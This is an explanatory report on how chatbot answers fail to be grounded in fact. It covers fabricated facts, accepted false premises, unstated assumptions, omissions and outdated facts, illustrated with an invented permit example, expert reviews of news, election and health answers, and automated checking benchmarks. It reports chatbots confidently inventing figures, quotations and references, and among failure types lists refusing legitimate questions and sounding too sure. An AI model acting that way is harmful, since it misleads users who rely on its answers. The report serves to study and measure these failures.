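# Factual grounding failures in chatbot answers: invented assumptions, missing facts and outdated knowledge

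## What does it mean for a chatbot's answer to be grounded in fact?

A chatbot's answer is grounded when it is supported by known facts, the user's own words, or a source that someone can check. Chatbots are programs that answer questions in conversation. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Their answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong, so the wording gives little help to a reader who doesn't already know the subject. An answer can be poorly grounded because it contains an invented detail, rests on a premise nobody established, includes an outdated fact, or leaves out a warning the reader needed. These failures arise at different stages of producing an answer.

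### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026), a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. A 300-word reply takes about 400 of these steps, none of which checks whether the text is true.

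The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts each next token better. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, describes pretraining on web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, and attributes most of the models' knowledge to this stage. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever its weights allow it to produce without looking anything up. The training text includes little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

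Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers next train it on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good reply. *Controllable AI* (2026) states that this step shapes how the model responds more than it adds new capability. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model generates its own answers, and training makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from human preferences. A question about a local permit has no automatic check, and a person comparing two replies can prefer the wrong one if it reads better.

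Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search for documents and place them in the model's input next to the user's message. Sharpton and colleagues treat this as the normal case because the assistants most researchers use commonly have such tools switched on by default. The model still predicts tokens in the same way, but its input now includes the retrieved documents.

A claim in the answer can therefore rest on parametric knowledge, the user's message or retrieved text, and any of these can fail to support it.

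Parametric knowledge has gaps, and the model tends to fill them. In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. (Facts that training text seldom repeats are the likeliest to go this way.)

A user's message can contain a falsehood or too little information. Psychologists have long asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many say "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with language models that get a fact wrong under one wording and right under another. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked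 three chatbots what PGGB stands for, without giving any context. All three answered without asking where the user had seen the letters: ChatGPT said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Retrieved text may be wrong or old, and even a good page does not guarantee a good answer. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which a user says the country of Freedonia is on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to the encyclopedia entry that the search returns, the Marx Brothers invented Freedonia and it has no capital. Despite having this entry in its input, the model answers "Freedstadt" and adds a population of two million. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that tools of this kind move the problem of verification elsewhere rather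 than solve it.

### Five ways to fail

A *fabricated fact* is a made-up claim about the world: an event, a figure, a quotation or a reference that does not exist.

A *false premise* is an untrue assumption in a user's question. The chatbot fails when it accepts the assumption and builds its answer on it instead of correcting the user.

An *unstated assumption* is a detail of the user's case or meaning that the model fills in without being told it and without saying so. The user has said nothing untrue. A reply that opens with "if you own the car" makes its assumption visible, so the reader can correct it. False premises and unstated assumptions are both *hallucinated assumptions*, which are premises that an answer depends on but nobody has established.

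An answer has an *omission* when it leaves out a fact and misleads or fails the reader as a result. Other missing facts don't count, because every answer leaves out most facts.

An *outdated fact* was once true and no longer is at the time of the answer.

### A made-up example: renewing a permit

In this invented case, a resident of the fictional town of Larkmoor tells a chatbot that their parking permit runs out on 30 June, mentions the one-month grace period that follows, and asks how to renew. The resident drives a company car but does not say so. The chatbot replies in six sentences.

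| Sentence in the answer | The facts in Larkmoor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| You can renew a resident permit on the council's website. | The council takes renewals there. | Sound |
| With your month of grace, you can apply at any time in July. | There is no grace period, and fines start on 1 July. | False premise accepted |
| A one-year permit costs £40. | The fee was £40 until April and is now £55. | Outdated fact |
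| Upload the vehicle registration certificate with your name on it. | The certificate of a company car names the employer, and the council wants the employer's letter too. | Unstated assumption |
| Under section 14 of the Larkmoor Parking Order, the council must decide within five working days. | The Order has nine sections and sets no deadline. | Fabricated fact |
| The council will then email you the new permit. | It will, but the permit has no force until the holder activates it online. | Omission |

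An evaluator can confirm the accurate sentence from the council's website alone. To catch the invented section 14, the evaluator needs the complete Order, because failing to find a section in a search is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. An evaluator who checks the £40 fee against an old price list would wrongly confirm it. Catching that error takes a current, dated list, and an earlier one to show that the figure is outdated rather than invented.

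Someone who grades the reply without seeing the question might accept the advice about July, because it follows reasonably from a one-month grace period. The evaluator also has to read and check what the user wrote.

An evaluator can't look up whose name is on the certificate in any public record. To spot the guess, they must know either the user's circumstances or that the council's rules differ for company cars. Knowing the rules is enough to show that the chatbot should have asked or made its answer conditional. The same sentence would have done no harm to a resident who owns their car, and nobody would have noticed that the chatbot had guessed.

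The last sentence is true, so a fact-checker who goes through the reply line by line will mark it correct. To see what is missing, the evaluator needs a list of everything a resident must do to end up with a valid permit, preferably drawn up before reading the reply.

The fabricated section is the most embarrassing of these errors but possibly the least harmful, because a resident who believes it waits five working days and then telephones. The month of grace and the missing activation step can each lead to a fine.

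### True of the world, true to the source

Suppose the chatbot took its £40 from last year's price list, which its search had returned. The sentence matches its source exactly but is still wrong. Researchers call agreement with a given source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*.

An answer can also be true of the world but contradict the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this reply as an error, but one who studies general knowledge questions would not.

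A chatbot's answer can also include a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may be right, but the reference text does not contain it. They call such an addition extrinsic and a contradiction of the source intrinsic. Kalai and colleagues (2025) instead use "extrinsic" for an error that contradicts the training data or external reality. Anyone comparing published rates has to check which definition each paper uses.

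Liu and colleagues try to get behind these labels by making the evaluator's choices explicit. The evaluator fixes a reference world $W$, which says what counts as true; a view $V$, which is the part of that world the model can see; and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts, such as "the document overrides the model's memory". Each claim $c$ in an answer $y$ to an input $x$ then comes out as true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if and only if at least one claim comes out false:

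$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \;\text{ such that }\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

$C(y)$ is the set of claims the answer makes, and $T_{W,P}$ is the function that evaluates them. The £40 figure passes if $W$ is last year's price list but fails if $W$ is the current one. Liu and colleagues concede that open-ended questions have no complete reference world, and recommend using a bounded, versioned one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.

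The formula can also miss errors in the permit answer. It can never detect an omission, because $C(y)$ contains only the claims the answer makes. It flags the instruction to upload a certificate "with your name on it" only if the evaluator first writes out the implied claim that the certificate carries the user's name. Liu and colleagues leave the extraction of claims to whoever designs the test, so two careful evaluators using the same formula could score the same reply differently.

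### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Machine translation researchers borrowed the word for output detached from the sentence it was supposed to translate, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still gave the standard meaning as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". After chatbots began answering questions without a source text, people increasingly used the word for false statements about the world.

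Researchers have not settled on a definition of "hallucination". Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

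Some of the disagreements affect which statements count as hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, includes statements that no training text supports, even if they are true, whereas the formula of Liu and colleagues counts only false claims. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, excludes errors that arise because the world has changed. In Xu's example, a learner who once learned that China's capital is Chang'an has outdated knowledge and has not hallucinated. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, list information missing because of a knowledge cutoff among the causes of one type of hallucination.

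Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that the word "hallucination" implies sensory experience, which language models do not have. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive, though they admit that fewer people know the term. Researchers also disagree about what "confabulation" means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, reserves it for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as a random seed. Its example is a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist through every rephrasing and change of settings, which is nearly the opposite.

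In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. They worry, reasonably, that saying chatbots "hallucinate" makes them seem human and shifts blame away from the people who build and use them. But on their account a chatbot is bullshitting even when its output is true, so the term describes how text is produced and cannot distinguish the sound sentence about the council's website from the invented section 14.

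Liu and colleagues consider a ban on the word "hallucination" unrealistic, and researchers use it throughout the literature. From here on, it means a plausible, confidently stated claim that is false or unsupported, including fabricated facts and hallucinated assumptions. "I don't know" is not a hallucination, and neither is a guess that the model clearly marks as one. Omissions are also excluded because they make no claim. An outdated fact would fit the definition, since it is false by the time it reaches the reader, but this report gives it a separate name, as Xu proposes. The £40 fee was once correct, and a current price list shows what replaced it, whereas section 14 never had any basis.

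## How do experts find the errors in an answer, and what have they found?

Someone who knew Larkmoor's parking rules could mark the invented permit answer in a few minutes. With real answers, most of the work is establishing the facts. Specialists have checked thousands of answers about news, elections and health, and the share they found faulty ranges from an eighth to nine tenths. Some chatbots do better than others, but much of that range comes from the reviewers' choice of questions and chatbot version, and above all from what they counted as a fault.

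### How an expert review works

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) illustrates the steps. It is an election study carried out for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation.

The researchers first chose 20 questions for each of ten US states. Fifteen were things a voter might ask, such as how to register or what identification to bring, and the researchers consulted current and former election officials to make sure the questions were realistic. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about non-citizens voting. They put every question to six chatbots in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers.

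Before grading, the researchers wrote a full answer to every voter question, using the websites of state and local election offices and news reports about court cases and new laws. Each of these benchmark answers included the deadlines, exceptions and coming changes that a voter would need, as well as the bare fact. (Physicians write similar lists, called rubrics, for grading medical answers.)

The team collected the answers in mid-June 2026, each in a fresh conversation with web search on. Election law changes, so an answer that was right in June can be wrong by October.

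A language model compared the claims in each answer to a voter question with the benchmark and flagged possible errors. Seven analysts then did the grading by hand. For the leading questions, the model did the grading and analysts checked 5% of its grades.

Experts often check a claim by opening the page the chatbot cites for it. Journalists did this on a large scale for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed account of China's exports, but many of the figures appeared in neither of the pages it cited, and the journalist could hardly tell which were true. Three of the four assistants in the study gave Norway's NRK convincing links to pages that did not exist.

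After finding an error, experts have to judge how serious it is. The election analysts gave their best grade to answers that were accurate, specific and clear. They had separate grades for outdated answers, for plainly wrong ones, and for answers that were basically correct but left out information a voter needed to avoid missing a deadline or having a ballot rejected. The journalists in the EBU study rated answers on accuracy, sourcing and several other criteria, and called an issue "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

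Two careful people can grade the same answer differently, so reviewers compare their verdicts. In the election study, analysts independently graded 300 answers a second time. In *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, a study of early chatbots' advice on appendicitis, three investigators scored each text on 16 criteria without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Their agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The CHART Collaborative (2025) drew up a common checklist of what studies of chatbot health advice should report. In the EBU study, project teams instead reviewed every issue that a journalist had called significant and checked whether the evidence supported it. This removes false alarms but does little to find errors that the journalist missed.

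### What a specialist notices

Specialists compare an answer with knowledge from outside it, because a faulty answer reads as well as a sound one and usually cites sources. Refusals are also rare. The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions that the broadcasters asked them.

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". The evaluator worked for Radio France and knew the segment was satire. Most other readers would think the answer was based on a respected broadcaster's reporting. When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's bin collectors had gone on strike, the answer contained three faulty quotations. The BBC's journalist could not find two of them anywhere, and Perplexity had reworded the third.

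Some answers put two events in the wrong order. ChatGPT said Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a court had cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. The police had reopened it during the appeal, as was clear from the BBC article ChatGPT cited. The journalist called the sentence "materially unfair" to the police.

Confident wording can make readers doubt something they remember correctly. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

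The EBU's companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the broadcasters' findings into 38 types of failure. The largest group, with fourteen types, concerns sourcing, from missing links to invented ones. Eight types concern accuracy, four concern direct quotes, and three concern missing or irrelevant context. Two concern opinions that the assistant presents as fact or credits to the wrong person, and one concerns judgements that the assistant adds to what its source said. The remaining six concern the assistant's general behaviour, such as refusing legitimate questions or sounding too sure.

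A single question about bird flu produced several types of error:

| Question | Answer | What the evaluator knew | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I worry about the bird flu? | ChatGPT: Shropshire and parts of Dorset have set up prevention zones where poultry must stay indoors. | All of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, and the places named had no order to keep birds indoors. | Fabricated fact |
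| Should I worry about the bird flu? | ChatGPT: There have been only seven cases in the UK and Europe. | Seven was the figure for the UK alone. | Wrong scope |
| Should I worry about the bird flu? | Copilot: A vaccine trial is under way in Oxford. | The cited BBC article dates from 2006. | Outdated information |
| Is surrogacy legal in the Czech Republic? | Perplexity: The law prohibits it. | Czech law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. | Wrong scope |
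| How long has Putin been president? | Perplexity: 25 years. | For four of those years he was prime minister. | Wrong relation between person and office |

The errors in the answers about surrogacy and Putin are hard to catch because the answers are close to the truth. The Lithuanian evaluator suspected that Perplexity had taken its number from a source that described Putin as having *ruled* for 25 years. The answer would have passed if it had used that verb. The error about surrogacy could do more damage, because a couple in Prague who read that the law prohibits surrogacy might give up on it even though no law forbids it.

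The Toolkit has error types for fabricated facts, outdated facts and omissions. The closest it has to a type for false premises is one for answers that depend too much on how the user words the question. It has no type for unstated assumptions, probably because the broadcasters asked questions like "Who is the Pope?", whose answers do not depend on who is asking. Reviews of news answers therefore provide little evidence of how often chatbots guess at a user's circumstances.

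### How often reviewers find errors in the news

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The shared questions were based on what audiences had been searching for, and some broadcasters added others on local and national stories. A total of 271 journalists reviewed 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. The main figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% of which had at least one significant issue. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

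The 45% could include answers in which every statement was correct, because an answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue. 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls from 45% to about 34%, and the sourcing figure from 31% to 18%. The broadcasters' wording may have contributed to these sourcing issues. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded by claiming to draw on a broadcaster without linking to it.

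The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy errors, from 18% to 22%. One in five is the better figure for how often a news answer got important facts wrong in mid-2025.

That figure is an average over very different questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 questions, but the share of answers with significant accuracy issues ranged from 8% at one to 40% at another. Chatbots may do worse in some languages, and some newsrooms may grade more strictly, but the EBU did not design the study to separate these effects.

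The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. In its own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the test had changed. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three assistants, which probably lowered their scores. It had also set the questions further in advance, which excluded many breaking stories and probably raised scores.

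### Voting rules and the four nations

The election study is a year newer and tested the models that people could use for free in June 2026. Analysts graded 29% of the 900 English answers to ordinary voter questions as incomplete (16%), outdated (6%) or wrong (6%); the figures are rounded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The chatbots from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Across all six chatbots, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

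In their summary, de la Fuente and colleagues count only the outdated and wrong answers, 12% in all, as potentially misleading. Their own grading scheme suggests a higher figure, since they defined the "incomplete" grade by the risk of a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. But they picked the ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national rate is probably lower. They asked each chatbot each question only once, so small differences between chatbots may be due to chance.

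Omissions seem to persist even as factual errors become less common. When States United, an American democracy organisation, repeated an earlier test of chatbots on voter questions, the answers were more accurate. But many of the correct answers were still incomplete, and the chatbots directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time, according to its *AI and Elections*.

British fact-checkers ran into a related problem. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them by hand. They used five criteria:

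- factuality, meaning that the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness;
- consistency from day to day and from one wording to another;
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old information as current, and one model at one point stopped giving a coherent answer. Where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Such an answer in effect assumes where the reader lives, and it omits the warning that readers elsewhere need.

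### Health answers under pressure

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 health questions each. Two experts rated the 250 answers for the audit, which was published in BMJ Open in April 2026. They judged 49.6% of the answers "problematic", with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly so, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

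BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers chose five subjects where misinformation is common (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. They also defined "problematic" broadly, as any answer that could plausibly lead a lay reader without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

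Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list and so gave the chatbots more chances to include a bad item. The chatbots did better on vaccines and cancer than on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. None of them produced a fully accurate list of references.

A review of newer models on a routine subject gives a lower figure than the BMJ Open audit. For *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, reviewers checked 44 answers about a wrist injury. They found a clinically inaccurate or misleading statement in eight, and potentially harmful advice in none. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash rather than ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The comparison can't show how much chatbots have improved, because the review used less challenging questions as well as newer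 models.

Chatbots still cite references that do not exist. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, researchers counted these references. Their share ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less useful to a reader but leaves less room for error.

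### What counts as a fault

The largest headline figure comes from Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers. Its reviewers covered 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that an answer about the US midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore had a material flaw but no factual error.

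The same gap between a broad count and a narrower one runs through the other reviews:

| Review | Broad count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, news, mid-2025 | 45% with any significant issue | 20% with a significant accuracy issue |
| BMJ Open audit, health, February 2025 | 50% problematic | 20% highly problematic |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, elections in English, June 2026 | 29% incomplete, outdated or wrong | 12% outdated or wrong |
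| Forum AI, elections, 2026 | 90% with an error, a partisan lean or a state-controlled source | 36% with a factual error |

The narrower counts are much closer to each other, though they still measure different things. They are also not necessarily the right ones to use, because an answer can be free of factual errors and still leave out a deadline that a voter needs to know.

### Which chatbot the reviewers tested

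In February 2026, Full Fact (2026) began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about online claims just before publishing its own fact checks of those claims. Over five months, its staff recorded 39 major errors, most about pictures and videos. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. The error count isn't accompanied by the total number of answers, so it doesn't give an error rate.

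Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer interface, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. This is partly fair, because two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation, and a developer interface can lack the instructions and safeguards of the consumer product. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then, Full Fact's articles could have been online for weeks or months, and its staff had already seen several chatbots correct themselves by citing those articles. Debunking a claim is much easier for a chatbot that can find a published fact check than for one asked about the claim on the day it first appears.

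OpenAI made the same point about the programming interface and added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That is a serious objection to the results on pictures, since a model may be unable to see what is behind a link. The models were still wrong to call fake pictures real, because a model that can't open a picture should say so.

The election study has a similar weakness, since it tested five of the six chatbots through programming interfaces. The EBU's broadcasters avoided this by using the consumer products, but by the time they published in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the ChatGPT answers, as the default in the free version.

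### Do people end up misinformed?

All these reviews count faulty answers, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured their effect on readers. Its researchers first surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, described in AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Each participant then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, especially on the subjects they had researched. Chatbots and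 search engines had almost exactly the same effect, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

The result is good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave people worse informed on the whole. It fits what reviewers have found about well-known falsehoods. In the election study, no chatbot endorsed the false claim in a leading English question more than 4% of the time. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

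People can gain knowledge on average even when many of a chatbot's answers are faulty, since someone can learn five true things and one false one. Search engines also lead people to wrong pages, so a chatbot that does as well as a search engine can still make errors. AISI's researchers note that they studied one country and one election, with a handful of models and short sessions. They also asked about large national issues, for which a chatbot has plenty of text to draw on. The trials did not test whether people learned the right deadline for returning a postal ballot in their own county.

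## Can the checking be done by machine?

Machines can do much of the checking, and AI developers already rely on them. Seven analysts graded the election answers and 271 journalists reviewed the EBU's. Human review like this is too slow and expensive for a company that wants to test every new version of a model on thousands of questions, so developers use language models as graders instead. These models are good at comparing a short answer with a known correct one. With long answers, they can estimate what share of the claims is false, but they are often wrong about a particular claim and tend to pass misleading answers that contain no false statements.

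### Short questions with one right answer

The simplest automatic test compares short answers with a key. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. OpenAI accepted a question only if two people independently arrived at the same answer and that answer would not change over time. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because the grader has the key, it only has to check whether the reply gives the same answer, even if the wording differs.

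SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are both closed-book tests, so the model answers only from what it learned in training. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced the second test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

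The test is best known for its "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page of current results, gives this formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Correct answers appear nowhere in it. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. It failed to give the right answer 40 times, and 24 of those were wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 60%, although it answered only 24% of all the questions wrongly. Model B knows much less and declines more often:

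| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36 |
| B | 20 | 32 | 48 | 40% | −12 |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate, but it gives more wrong answers and has a lower net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). A model that declined every question would be useless but have a hallucination rate of zero.

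### The latest scores

When Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had raised the best accuracy on the original questions to 67%, according to the test's results page. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new set, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67.

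Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 fails to get 21% of the questions right and answers about 12% wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. The best model on the test therefore still gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer. The table compares it with four others. Artificial Analysis gave the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for Opus 5.5 and the Gemini models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

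| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon also scores 4% at medium effort, so a model's rate can depend on its settings. The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model.

Because the questions changed, it is hard to follow a model family over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort and on the old questions. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the new questions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse.

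Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, so models could learn the answers in training. That does not seem to have happened so far. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

### What a closed-book test leaves out

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, but a closed-book test measures only what a model can answer from memory. A model that guesses badly from memory may do well with search. Parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training, still matters during a search because the model needs it to choose the right search terms. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without knowledge of the protocol might search for "Multi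 Client Persistence".

The grading also doesn't account for partial hedging. If the year is wrong, "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure" gets the same mark as "1987", even though the hedged answer gives the reader a reason to check. A model that replies with a clarifying question has not attempted an answer, so its rate improves even if it would have invented one once the user replied.

Artificial Analysis asks a model each question only once. Kim and colleagues tried 30 rewordings of every question on models from the Gemma and Llama families, and some wrong answers became correct when the wording changed. They needed about ten rewordings to reliably distinguish these errors from ones that persisted. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

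### Splitting a long answer into claims

A reply of several paragraphs has no single correct version to put in a key. A machine can instead split the reply into claims, look for evidence on each, and label it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. With $C(y)$ again standing for the claims in an answer, and $K$ for the evidence, the answer's claim-level precision is the share that the evidence supports:

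$$\text{precision}(y) = \frac{\left|\{\,c \in C(y) : K \text{ supports } c\,\}\right|}{|C(y)|}$$

If each of the six sentences about the Larkmoor parking permit counts as one claim, a checker with access to the council's website but not the full Parking Order finds support for two: the council takes renewals online, and it emails the permit. The website contradicts the month of grace and the £40 fee. The checker can't verify the deadline in section 14, or that the resident's name is on the vehicle certificate. Precision is 2 out of 6, or 33%. Some checkers leave unverifiable claims out of the count, which raises the score to 2 out of 4, or 50%.

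Min, Krishna and colleagues established the method in 2023 with FActScore. They had models write short biographies, split the biographies into single facts and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Human annotators found support for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores, but these scores are averages, so facts wrongly passed and facts wrongly failed partly cancel out.

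In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind built a checker, SAFE, that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then runs several searches and judges the claim from the results. It agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. This suggests that SAFE is at least as good as a hurried crowdworker, but it is little evidence of how SAFE compares with a specialist.

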